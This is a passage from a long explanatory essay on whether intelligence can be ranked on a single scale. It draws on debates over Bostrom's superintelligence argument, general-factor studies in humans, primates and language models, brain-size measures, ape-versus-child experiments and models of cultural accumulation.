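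Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a narrower complaint about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom writes equations that treat intelligence as a single growing number. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) argues that Bostrom's expectation of a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence depends on this simplification. Processing speed, memory and brain size can be measured, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence across species. Davis accepts that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between a mouse and a man. But he denies that this makes it quick to cross, partly because scientists know less about the rare processes that made Einstein exceptional than about the ones everybody shares.

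The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The reply points out that Bostrom had called the single number a simplification, and had written that learning an AI had an IQ of 6,455 would give us no idea what it could do. It then restates the argument without an overall scale, borrowing from the philosopher David Chalmers. People may build systems that program better than they do. Those systems may build still better programmers, and gains in programming may bring gains in other specific abilities.

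This is a good fix, but the argument now depends mostly on its last step. An AI that became a superb programmer but stayed mediocre at persuasion or strategy would pose a different problem from the one Bostrom describes. MIRI lists this as an open question.

The 2026 paper by Chilson and Schwitzgebel gives a fuller argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
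2. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and a mind can do well in some and badly in others.
3. Nobody has a non-arbitrary way to list and weight them all. If one model gives a mind an intelligence of 3.56, another model, about as plausible, will give it a very different number.
4. A single number might still be a decent summary if abilities rose and fell together. But they correlate poorly between species, and to some extent within them.
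5. Reducing intelligence to one number therefore throws away a huge amount of information.

In their own "nonlinear model", general intelligence varies by degree along many dimensions and is always relative to the goals and environments someone has in mind.

The third step is hard to deny if the list includes every possible environment. Humans can't sense electric fields in water or survive in the deep sea, and they would do badly on a test designed around a dolphin's abilities. But arbitrary weights don't matter when every reasonable choice gives the same order, as with Cleo. The fourth step is a factual claim, and for humans the evidence is largely against it.

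Chilson and Schwitzgebel also distinguish *familiar intelligence* from *strange intelligence*. A mind is familiar to the degree that it thinks like us. It is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do on tasks that take intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it uses the same mechanisms we do. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses in most respects, and AI systems are stranger than either. Strangeness is separate from level of ability. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) likewise notes that we can regard a mind as radically non-human and still compare it with humans at reasoning or planning.

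Researchers can alter a picture in ways no human notices and make an image-recognition program mislabel it completely. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that humans can't see. Critics had taken the mistakes as proof that the programs understood nothing, but people fall for optical illusions too, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. So a bizarre mistake doesn't prove that a machine is stupid, and a high IQ score doesn't prove that it has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in a person.

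Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that humans will probably keep some advantages as long as their minds are built differently from AI systems. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the absence of a single scale, and particular weaknesses tend to disappear. Expertium had to correct a claim that the chatbot with the word-counting problem couldn't finish a Pokémon game, and a commenter reported that another model, OpenAI's o3, got the word count right.

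### Why one number works fairly well for people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Later researchers have found the same pattern across many tests, populations and cultures. Spearman proposed that a single *general factor*, or g, explains this pattern.

To extract such a factor, statisticians weight the tests to capture as much as possible of the differences between people. If five tests were unrelated, the best weighted score would capture only 20% of the variance (the usual measure of how much scores differ). If every pair of tests correlated at 0.4, it would capture 52%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a typical figure of 40 to 60% for real human tests.

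This partly answers the complaint about arbitrary weights, because the weights come from the data. The choice of tests also matters less than one might expect. Krakauer cites work in which general factors from independently built sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95. The general factor predicts education, job performance and health. But it leaves around half of the variance unexplained, so two people with the same general score can have quite different strengths.

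Psychologists disagree about whether g is a thing in the head. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that every test draws on many small processes, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. Another theory holds that abilities help each other grow, as reading helps a child to learn history. On the last two accounts, g summarises a person's abilities but doesn't cause them, much as a share index summarises the market without moving it. If either is right, we can't assume that a mind with different parts or a different upbringing will have the same bundle of abilities.

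Even in humans, the general factor, g, describes how a population varies, not how general any one mind is. A population of identical geniuses would have no g, because there would be no differences to explain. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) tried to measure generality in a single individual. They describe two agents that each solve 15 of the same 24 problems. One reliably solves the easy problems and fails the hard ones. The other solves some problems and fails others at every level of difficulty, and fails every problem in one subject.

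Their method plots each agent's success rate against difficulty. *Capability* is the area under the curve, and *generality* measures how sharply success gives way to failure at one level of difficulty. The agent that reliably solves the easy problems counts as more general because it solves everything up to a certain difficulty. Two numbers are better than one here because they distinguish an assistant that can do all simple things but nothing harder from a brilliant specialist. On a set of letter puzzles, one human had higher generality but lower capability than the program used for comparison. The scores still depend on how the researchers measure difficulty, and what is hard for a person may be easy for a machine.

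### Looking for a general factor in animals and machines

Biologists have looked for a similar factor in other primates. If one species beats another at one task and loses to it at a second, some abilities must be specific to particular kinds of task. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) note in *A Modular Mind?* that such reversals are fairly common, so the open question is how much of the variation a common factor explains. Deaner and colleagues compared 24 primate genera and attributed about 85% of the variance to one factor, while Reader and colleagues compared 62 species and attributed over 65%.

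Amici and colleagues got a much lower figure from 99 animals of seven species, tested on up to 17 tasks involving memory, self-control, tracking hidden food and choosing the right cloth or string to pull. General differences between species accounted for 17% of the variance, and differences specific to a kind of task accounted for another 17%. They suspect that earlier studies overstated the common factor by pooling species rankings from experiments with different procedures. Tests that are too alike can also inflate the factor. Mice, for example, have shown a general factor on "diverse" tasks that nearly all involved finding their way around.

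Studies of individuals within one species also disagree. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* reported a general factor in 22 cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, but in a separate study one factor was not enough to explain how chimpanzees differed. Poor measurement may be part of the reason. In *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023) tested 43 great apes every two weeks for a year and a half and found stable abilities that correlated with each other. But one of their five tasks, choosing the larger of two piles of food, had a reliability of only about 0.5, so about half of the variation in scores was noise. If two abilities correlate at 0.6 and their tests have reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.5, the scores will correlate at only about 0.37. A weak correlation between animal tests is therefore poor evidence that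 the abilities are separate.

AI models show a stronger general factor than people do. One factor accounted for 66% of the variance in benchmark results in a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

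Some of this is progress over time. Newer models tend to do better than older ones on most tasks, so scores would correlate even if no shared ability linked the tasks. When Krakauer removed the trend with release date, his figure fell from 90% to 77%. Models also learn from much the same text, and their makers try to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models appeared in 2024, with its share on four benchmarks falling from 92% to 64%. As he acknowledges, the 64% comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence. He also finds that most correlations between benchmarks turn negative once he removes the general factor, with an average of −0.24, and treats this as a sign of specialisation. But when five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, removing it forces the average to about −0.25 whatever the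 models are like. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative, because competition mathematics and advanced science questions remain positively correlated after the removal, while simple arithmetic problems and advanced science are negatively correlated.

Finding one general factor among people and another among AI models would not be enough to rank both groups on one line. Suppose three people score 6, 7 and 8 at counting words and 1, 2 and 3 at writing code, while three chatbots score 1, 2 and 3 at counting and 6, 7 and 8 at code. Within each group the two abilities are perfectly correlated, so the ranking is clear. But every person beats every chatbot at counting and loses to every chatbot at code.

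### Scoring a mind on every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that avoids populations altogether. It scores an *agent*, anything that acts and receives rewards, on every environment that a computer program could generate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Υ is the weighted sum (Σ) of these expected rewards over all the environments, and each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to specify counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

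In principle this gives every mouse, person and machine a single score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an environment, but the definition can be useful without being a practical test. A more serious problem is that the ranking depends on the weights, as it did with Ada and Ben. For any two agents that ever act differently, someone could write an environment that rewards what one does and punishes what the other does, so no agent beats another everywhere.

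The weights in turn depend on the programming language. With just two environments, one with a 5-bit program and the other with an 8-bit program, the weights are 1/32 and 1/256. If agent A earns 0.5 in the first environment and 1 in the second, while agent B earns 0.7 and 0, B wins by 0.022 to 0.020. A different language might swap the program lengths, and then A would win by 0.033 to 0.003.

The choice of language can change the weights enormously, though mathematicians often ignore it because program lengths in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, enough for a translator between them. A translator of 100 bits allows the weights to differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in 2015 that a contrived enough choice of language can give almost any agent a very high or very low score. Favouring simple environments is reasonable,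 in the spirit of Occam's razor, but the environments with short programs aren't necessarily the ones that matter to minds on Earth.

### Does superiority need a single scale?

The website If Anyone Builds It cites Davis's paper as an example of the critique that intelligence has many dimensions. The website agrees that intelligence isn't a single number and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, since capabilities can run into bottlenecks. But it argues that animal intelligence also has many dimensions, and humans still far outclass chimpanzees.

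A reader of Expertium's post suggested a contest that a chimpanzee should win: a race through the treetops against an athletic man. The chimpanzee would probably have better judgement as well as stronger arms, because it knows which route to take and which branches to avoid. So humans don't beat chimpanzees at every task, or even at every mental task. But people who want to clear a forest don't need to race the chimpanzees living in it. They have the advantage because they are better at the things that decide the conflict and have enough control over events to avoid contests they would lose, and neither of these requires ranking minds on a single scale.

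AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* makes a similar point with a parody paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human because height, weight and volume are different things and there is no agreed measure of "largeness". The joke works because a cargo ship is larger than a human by all three measures, but it wouldn't work for a tall, thin robot that weighed less than a person. The parody refutes Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, but it doesn't show whether AI systems will surpass humans on every measure of intelligence or only on some.

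How abilities combine also matters. Compare a mind that scores 9, 9 and 1 on three abilities with one that scores 5 on each. If any of the three will do the job, the uneven mind wins easily. If the job needs all three, it may fail because of its weakest ability. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who helped with the AGI Friday piece, expects AI systems to learn to avoid what they do badly, as people learn to switch on the light before entering a dark room. But he thinks a system attempting something really big will run into trouble with some things it is very bad at. He still sees a danger, but one that looks stranger than a story in which the machine solves every problem smoothly.

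The chimpanzee comparison therefore shows that one kind of mind can dominate another even if there is no single scale of intelligence, but not that every large difference between minds leads to domination. Davis asks what would follow if a supercomputer were to humans what an elephant is to a mouse. Mice have got along perfectly well even though elephants have far bigger brains.

In ordinary dealings between two minds, the gap that matters is the difference in their ability at whatever they are doing together. A chess engine plays far better than a grandmaster, but it can't discuss the game. Two minds can be nearly equal at one activity and far apart at another, even when the activities seem closely related.

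People are used to judging strangers from small samples, which works tolerably well because human abilities tend to go together. An employer who hires a programmer can assume that she can count the words in her own report, but has to check whether a chatbot can do the same.

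## How large is the step from other animals to humans, and what made it?

Humans are far better than chimpanzees at the things that decide who controls a forest, but worse at moving through the treetops, so the size of the gap depends on what we compare. Charles Darwin's classic answer, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), was that the mental difference between humans and other animals is "one of degree and not of kind". He still thought the difference was large, though people sometimes take the phrase to mean that he thought it was small. In a passage that Penn (2011) quotes in the talk *why are we so odd?*, Darwin called the difference "enormous" and added that it would still be "immense" if someone had improved an ape as much as breeders have improved the dog since it was a wolf.

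Two animals differ in degree if one has more of an ability they share, and in kind if one has an ability the other lacks altogether. A difference of degree can produce a difference of kind. For example, an aeroplane at take-off is going only slightly faster than it was a second earlier, but now it can fly. A difference of kind in this sense is a threshold, so it doesn't depend on the choice of unit, unlike claims about how far apart two animals are in intelligence.

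### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) made the best-known attack on Darwin's formula in *Darwin's mistake*. They accept that evolution connects humans to other animals without any unbridgeable gap, but they dispute his formula as a description of what minds alive today can do.

Many animals can learn relations that they perceive directly, such as one branch being thicker than another. Humans also compare relations with each other. A preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues argue that only humans can do this systematically, and that it underlies abilities such as analogy, logical inference and reasoning about unseen causes, like physical forces or another person's beliefs. Comparing relations requires representing the role a thing plays separately from the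 thing itself. Someone who kept track only of the parts of "Mary chased John" couldn't tell it apart from "John chased Mary".

Animals had seemed to pass tests of this ability. In the matching task, a subject shown two identical objects (AA) should choose another identical pair (BB) over a mismatched pair (CD), and a subject shown a mismatched pair should choose another mismatched pair. In 1983 David Premack reported that only chimpanzees with language training could do this, but baboons, pigeons and apes without such training have since passed some version of the task.

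Penn and colleagues think these animals may not be comparing relations at all. An animal could estimate how varied each display looks, then pick a varied display after a varied one and a uniform display after a uniform one. One measure of variety is *entropy*, which for a set of pictures that all differ is the base-two logarithm of the number of pictures. Sixteen different pictures have an entropy of 4 bits and two have 1 bit, while identical pictures have 0 bits however many there are. So an animal that relies on variety should find "different" much harder to recognise with two pictures than with sixteen, but should find "same" no harder.

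In a 2001 study by Joël Fagot and colleagues, two baboons and two people learned the matching task with sixteen pictures in each display. When the researchers cut the number to two, the people did about as well as before. The baboons did as well as before on the "same" trials but fell to chance on the "different" trials.

The result is neat, but it comes from two baboons. In a later study by Fagot and Roger Thompson, six of 29 baboons learned to match pairs after very long training. Variety also affects people's answers, though most people treat "all the same" as a separate category. And an animal that could have passed a test by a simple method may also have a better one. Penn and colleagues make similar arguments about many other abilities, from spatial reasoning to deception, and conclude that there is "compelling evidence of an absence" of higher-order reasoning in animals. That seems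 too strong, because showing that the popular tests can't establish the ability doesn't show that no animal has it.

The journal printed the paper with responses from other researchers. Bownds (2008), in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*, found them mostly hostile, with several commentators citing flexible reasoning in dolphins and birds. Some responses discussed where the human ability comes from. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, pointed out that nobody yet knows which early experiences lead children to relational thought, and that animals given those experiences might get further. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, was convinced that animals don't handle such rules the way humans do, but asked whether the difference comes from external symbol systems, most obviously language. Stella Christie and Dedre Gentner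 gave this suggestion some support in 2014, when they reported that young children did better at the matching task if experimenters used the words "same" and "different".

The dispute over whether humans differ from other animals in degree or in kind is also smaller than it looks. Penn and colleagues reject a difference of degree, yet they describe a discontinuity "in the degree to which" human and animal minds resemble a system of symbols. In their reply to the commentators, they concluded that their view was closer to Darwin's than to the views of many of their contemporaries. It is still unclear whether apes lack this kind of reasoning altogether or do it badly and with great effort, and how much of the human advantage is there before a child learns any words.

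### Brain size by subtraction and by ratio

Brains at least come with units. The most popular measure for comparing species is the *encephalization quotient*, which divides an animal's brain weight by the weight one would expect for a mammal of its size. The formula in Harry Jerison's *Evolution of the Brain and Intelligence* (1973), with both weights in grams, is:

EQ = brain weight / (0.12 × body weight^(2/3))

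A 20-gram mouse with a 0.4-gram brain has an encephalization quotient (brain mass divided by the mass expected for a mammal of its body size) of 0.45. The quotient is 2.5 for a 50-kilogram chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain and 7.3 for a 60-kilogram person with a 1,350-gram brain. These are close to the usual figures of 0.5, 2.5 and 7.5.

Scott Alexander used those figures to revisit the two drawings in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, but couldn't decide what the figures showed. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if you subtract the quotients (5 units against 2), but smaller if you divide them. A chimpanzee's quotient is five times a mouse's, while a human's is only three times a chimpanzee's.

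A worse problem is that the quotient falls when a person gains weight. If the 60-kilogram person gains 30 kilograms, their quotient drops from 7.3 to 5.6, which is nearly as large as the difference between a mouse's quotient and a chimpanzee's. Nobody thinks gaining weight affects the mind this much. Dividing by body size makes sense if a larger body needs more brain to run it, but it is far from obvious that this need grows at the rate in the formula.

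The Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts brain cells by dissolving brain tissue into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float, then counting the nuclei in samples of it. Human brains have about 86 billion neurons, of which about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language. She estimated her figures for chimpanzees from how neuron numbers scale with brain size in other primates.

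| Measure | Mouse | Chimpanzee | Human | Chimpanzee ÷ mouse | Human ÷ chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encephalization quotient | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 71 million | about 28 billion | 86 billion | about 390 | about 3 |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 14 million | about 6 billion | 16 billion | about 430 | about 2.7 |

Neuron counts have a true zero and equal steps, so they can be compared by subtraction or by ratio, but the two methods disagree about which step is larger. A human has 58 billion more neurons than a chimpanzee, which has only 28 billion more than a mouse. But a human has only about three times as many as a chimpanzee, which has hundreds of times as many as a mouse. Neurons are an input to intelligence, so the right method depends on how they contribute to ability. Subtraction would be right if each additional neuron added the same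 amount of ability, and ratios would be right if each doubling did.

Herculano-Houzel's main finding is that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Rodent neurons get larger as brains get larger, so a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. Primate neurons stay about the same size, so a primate brain gains neurons roughly in proportion to its weight. An ordinary primate brain as heavy as a human's should have around 90 billion neurons, which is about what humans have. She argues that the high human encephalization quotient partly reflects the great apes' unusually large bodies for their brains.

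This weighs against the idea that humans have a radically new kind of brain, as far as cell numbers can show. It doesn't rule out a change in wiring, and neuron counts are an imperfect guide to ability. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is heavily involved in controlling movement. Only about 5.6 billion are in its cortex. Humans have more cortical neurons than elephants, but researchers using another method have estimated 37 billion in the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human figure.

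Simple measures of brain size predict some behaviour. In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues reported that, across 24 genera of non-human primates compared on many mental tests, overall brain size predicted the results better than the encephalization quotient did. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. In one task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube instead of reaching straight for the visible food. In the other, an animal that had repeatedly found food under one container watched someone move it to another and had to search there instead. Across species, total brain volume was the best predictor of success.

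Ravens are an exception even here. Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave them the tube task in 2016, and the birds performed as well as chimpanzees, even though a raven's brain is a small fraction of the size of a chimpanzee's. Bird brains pack their neurons very densely, which may be part of the explanation. A task on which ravens and chimpanzees both score close to 100% can't show how far humans are beyond either.

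### Apes and small children on the same tests

To measure the step, researchers have to give apes and humans the same tests. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) is the largest such comparison. It tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on 16 tasks, which took each participant three to five hours. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as finding hidden food or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were about dealing with someone else. The researchers chose children too young to have had any schooling, though they had been talking for about a year.

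On the physical tasks the children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68%, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks the children averaged 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. Scores on the individual tasks vary much more than these averages.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering where a reward is | 91% | 95% | 85% |
| Following a reward as its location changes | 57% | 70% | 47% |
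| Judging which amount is larger | 71% | 66% | 64% |
| Using noise to find a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Learning a solution from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence, because then the children should have done better on both kinds of task. They concluded that the basic human difference is a set of social skills for taking part in a culture, which lets children acquire everything else.

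The tie on physical tasks depends on the stick task, which was a single attempt but counts as much as tasks with a dozen or more trials. Without it, the children average 73% on physical tasks and the chimpanzees 68%. The children also clearly outperformed both ape species on the other three tasks that required understanding causes. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may therefore specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would fit Penn's theory about as well as their own.

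Many of the percentages also include lucky guesses. If a task has two options, the chimpanzees' 61% is only 11 points better than guessing, while the children's 85% is 35 points better. The experimenters were human, which could have helped the children, although earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant effect from using a human in place of another ape.

The chimpanzees were nearly mature, at ten years old on average, while the children averaged two and a half, so one could reasonably read the tie as a sign of how far ahead humans are. But a child of that age already has a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and if extra neurons improved thinking across the board, the children should have done better than they did. The study shows that the human advantage appears early in some abilities and late in others, but it can't measure the gap between adults.

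An older kind of experiment seems to offer a simple measure, the number of trials an animal needs to learn a rule. In an *oddity* task, an animal sees three objects and gets a reward for choosing the odd one out. In a harder version, the other two objects aren't identical but share some property, such as colour. In Irwin Bernstein's 1961 experiment with the harder version, apes needed 530 to 640 trials and monkeys 940 to 2,060, according to Thomas and Frost's *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys* (1983). Strong, Drash and Hedges repeated the comparison in 1968 with rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees.

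The 1968 study is probably the source of some figures that circulate in online arguments about the two drawings. They give 1,470 trials for monkeys, 1,310 for chimpanzees, 760 for children aged four to six and 138 for the best humans. Someone who quoted them concluded that the range among humans (622 trials) is about as wide as the gap between the slowest humans and monkeys (710 trials). That is roughly right, but the slowest humans were small children, so the range mostly reflects age. The two studies also differ on how far apart apes and monkeys are. Bernstein's apes learned faster than any of his monkeys, while these chimpanzees needed only about 11% fewer trials than the monkeys.

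Trial counts also depend heavily on the procedure. Thomas and Frost trained four squirrel monkeys on the easier version of the task. When the same three objects came back on every trial, the monkeys needed an average of 37 trials per problem, perhaps because they could memorise the right object. With new objects on each trial, they took an average of 970 to reach a stricter standard. Thomas has described another objection to ranking species by trial counts, which is that a slow learner may just be less hungry, or worse at seeing the objects. If it eventually learns the rule, it has the ability that the task tests. This objection is fair, but accepting it means giving up on measuring distances between species and only listing what each can do.

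### Why humans have done so much more

No test of this kind shows a gap nearly as large as the difference between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved. Humans farm most of the good land on Earth and have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. There are three main explanations for this mismatch, which can all be partly true.

One answer is that individual humans are much more able. Alexander suggests that humans may be to brainpower what whales are to size. Once the ancestors of whales found a niche where being large was an advantage and their bodies could support it, they grew enormous in a short time by evolutionary standards. Human brains have roughly tripled in size over the last few million years, and adults can learn things that no ape has learned, such as algebra.

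Greater individual ability can't explain most of human achievement, because most of it came long after our brains reached their present size. People had brains as large as ours well over 100,000 years ago, but they had no farms until about 12,000 years ago and no writing until a little over 5,000 years ago.

*How Smart Are Humans?*, a post on an online forum, proposes that humans are only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps by a factor of 1.5, but have an inborn capacity for complex language that no other species has. This one-off change could account for most of the difference between what humans and other primates have achieved. Humans couldn't have reached the Moon without language, and nobody knows what orangutans would have done with it. A change like this might not be repeatable above the human level. The post gives no unit for the 1.5, but its argument doesn't depend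 on the number.

The post supports this with stories of "feral" children who grew up without human company and seemed no better than animals at solving problems. This is poor evidence because, as readers pointed out, some of these children may have had disabilities from birth, and others had suffered terrible neglect. Better evidence comes from Nicaragua, where some deaf adults grew up among hearing people without learning any spoken or signed language. They have jobs, handle money and communicate through gestures of their own. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues found that these adults could not reliably produce or match exact numbers above three. So people can manage much of ordinary life without language, but language seems to help with some kinds of thinking.

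Attempts to teach language to apes suggest that teaching alone isn't enough. The most successful pupil was probably Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up around people talking and using a keyboard of symbols. He responded correctly to about 70% of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, slightly more than a two-year-old girl who took the same test. The girl went on to speak in full sentences, as children do, but Kanzi never did. Apes evidently have some of what language requires, but they stop at a level that children pass through in a few months.

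The third explanation is accumulated culture. Tomasello (2007), a psychologist who also worked on the comparison of apes and children, holds that human cognition differs because people learn through others and work together, not because they have more individual brainpower. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich develops the same idea in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived there comfortably, partly on a flour made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers also made the flour, but apparently without all the steps needed to remove a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills ate large amounts of it, grew steadily weaker, and died. The only survivor of their small party was John King, whom the Yandruwandha took in.

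Burke and Wills had human brains and language, but they lacked a recipe that no single person had worked out, and they couldn't work it out themselves in time. Their failure is strong evidence that human survival depends on inherited knowledge, though it doesn't show that apes could have accumulated the same knowledge if they had been better at copying.

Experiments suggest that they fall short at copying. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and small children how to open a puzzle box, and included some pointless steps. When the box was transparent, so that the steps were visibly useless, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, while the children copied everything. Skipping steps is more sensible with a transparent box, but copying them all is safer with nardoo, because nobody can see what each step is for.

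In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues tested whether groups could build on their own discoveries. Their puzzle box had three stages, each depending on the one before and giving a better reward. After 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. Eight groups of three- and four-year-old children had two and a half hours, and in five of those groups at least two children reached the last stage. The children taught and copied each other and shared rewards, and those who did more of this got further.

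### How a small difference in copying can run away

Accurate copying matters so much because errors compound. Suppose a technique has 20 steps, each learner watches one teacher, and one wrong step ruins the result. If learners get each step right 99.7% of the time, the technique has about a 94% chance of surviving each generation, and at 99.8% the chance rises to about 96%.

Suppose that people invent new techniques by combining old ones, so that each generation adds 5% to the stock. The stock then shrinks slightly each generation in a group that keeps 94% of its techniques, and grows slightly in a group that keeps 96%. If both start with 100 techniques, after 500 generations (perhaps 12,500 years) the less accurate group has one or two left and the more accurate group has about 21,000. The members of the more accurate group are no cleverer, and they copy each step only a tenth of a percentage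 point more accurately.

This example assumes that each technique passes down a single chain of people. Henrich (2004) worked out a more realistic model, in which everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Most fall short, but a few do better than their model, by luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of them. The group's average skill changes in each generation by:

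change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, and N is the number of learners. In a group of 500 with β equal to 1, skill falls by about 0.2 per generation if α is 7 and rises by about 0.3 if α is 6.5. With α at 7, a group needs about 616 learners to avoid losing skill. So the same people could gain or lose skill depending on how many of them there are.

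Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its few thousand people seem to have given up bone tools and fishing over the following millennia, and he argued that the population had become too small to maintain its skills. Other researchers dispute this because changes in climate or diet might explain the losses, and studies of whether larger populations have more complex tools have given mixed results. Whatever happened in Tasmania, if existing knowledge helps people to invent, there is a threshold below which a culture stagnates and above which it keeps growing.

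Humans are much better than apes at copying, at least on Herrmann's test. Learning from a demonstration produced the widest gap of all 16 tasks, with children scoring 86% and chimpanzees 10%. The models show that a much smaller gap would have been enough for accumulation, which makes it hard to infer how capable minds are from what they achieve. A spacecraft is evidence that its builders' ancestors crossed the threshold for accumulation, but it is very weak evidence of how far past it they were.

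The cultural explanation still needs an initial mental difference between individual humans and apes, because cultural learning relies on abilities that are stronger in children than in apes, including copying a demonstration, guessing what a teacher intends and following speech. Penn and colleagues think the difference runs deeper than language or culture can explain. They quote Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy's claim that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have mental skills not very different from an ape's. Penn's theory predicts that such a child would still reason about relations as no ape can. Nobody can ethically run the experiment. But both sides could be right about much of the evidence if there was a modest change in what individual brains can learn and an enormous change in what there is for them to learn.

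Language may have improved both copying and individual thinking, since people use it to talk to each other and also to remind themselves of things, plan and write lists. According to one reply to *How Smart Are Humans?*, humans probably have a crude version of whatever gave them their advantage, because a species would begin to take over as soon as its version was barely good enough. This is plausible, although the long delay between large brains and farming suggests that reaching that level wasn't sufficient by itself.

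### What it can mean that the progress was not linear

People who argue about the two drawings often say that progress from simple animals to humans wasn't linear. In one sense this is trivially true, because humans don't descend from mice or chimpanzees, so there was no progression from one to the next.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the step from chimpanzees to humans is larger than the step from mice to chimpanzees. In both encephalization quotient and number of neurons, it is larger by subtraction but smaller by ratio. On behavioural tests, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is close to zero for remembering where food is and very wide for learning from a demonstration. There is better evidence that humans crossed thresholds other animals have not, and it doesn't depend on the choice of unit. No ape has acquired full human language, and no other species has built up anything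 close to human technology.

The claim could also be about the input curve, meaning that a threefold increase in neurons brought much more than a threefold increase in ability. That might be true, but nobody has a scale of ability to check it with. Achievements are a bad substitute, because they kept growing for tens of thousands of years while brains didn't.

The strongest case for a curve is based on achievement, which rose slowly for most of human history and then very steeply. But this curve describes whole populations over time, and it can bend sharply while the ability of individuals stays level. A hunter of 50,000 years ago would rank right beside a modern engineer by number of neurons, but much nearer to the chimpanzee by what each one's society could build.

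## How wide is the human range?

The *human range* is the distance between the least and the most able humans at a task, leaving out severe impairment. People who think it is narrow usually argue from how similar human brains are. Those who think it is wide point to differences in performance, such as that a strong chess player almost always beats a casual one and that some mathematicians solve problems most people couldn't state.

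*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, argues in detail that the human range is wide. It points out that at most tasks some people do barely better than someone who can't do the task at all. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Programmers supposedly differ tenfold in productivity, though people dispute this. Most of these comparisons leave out people who never entered the field.

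The Putnam result also shows that such a ratio can mean very little. Everyone who enters knows a good deal of mathematics, so a score of zero means only that the problems were too hard to measure that knowledge. Adding a few easy questions would turn an infinite ratio into a modest one. AI Impacts warns that learning and non-cognitive skills may explain part of these differences.

### Broken copies of one design

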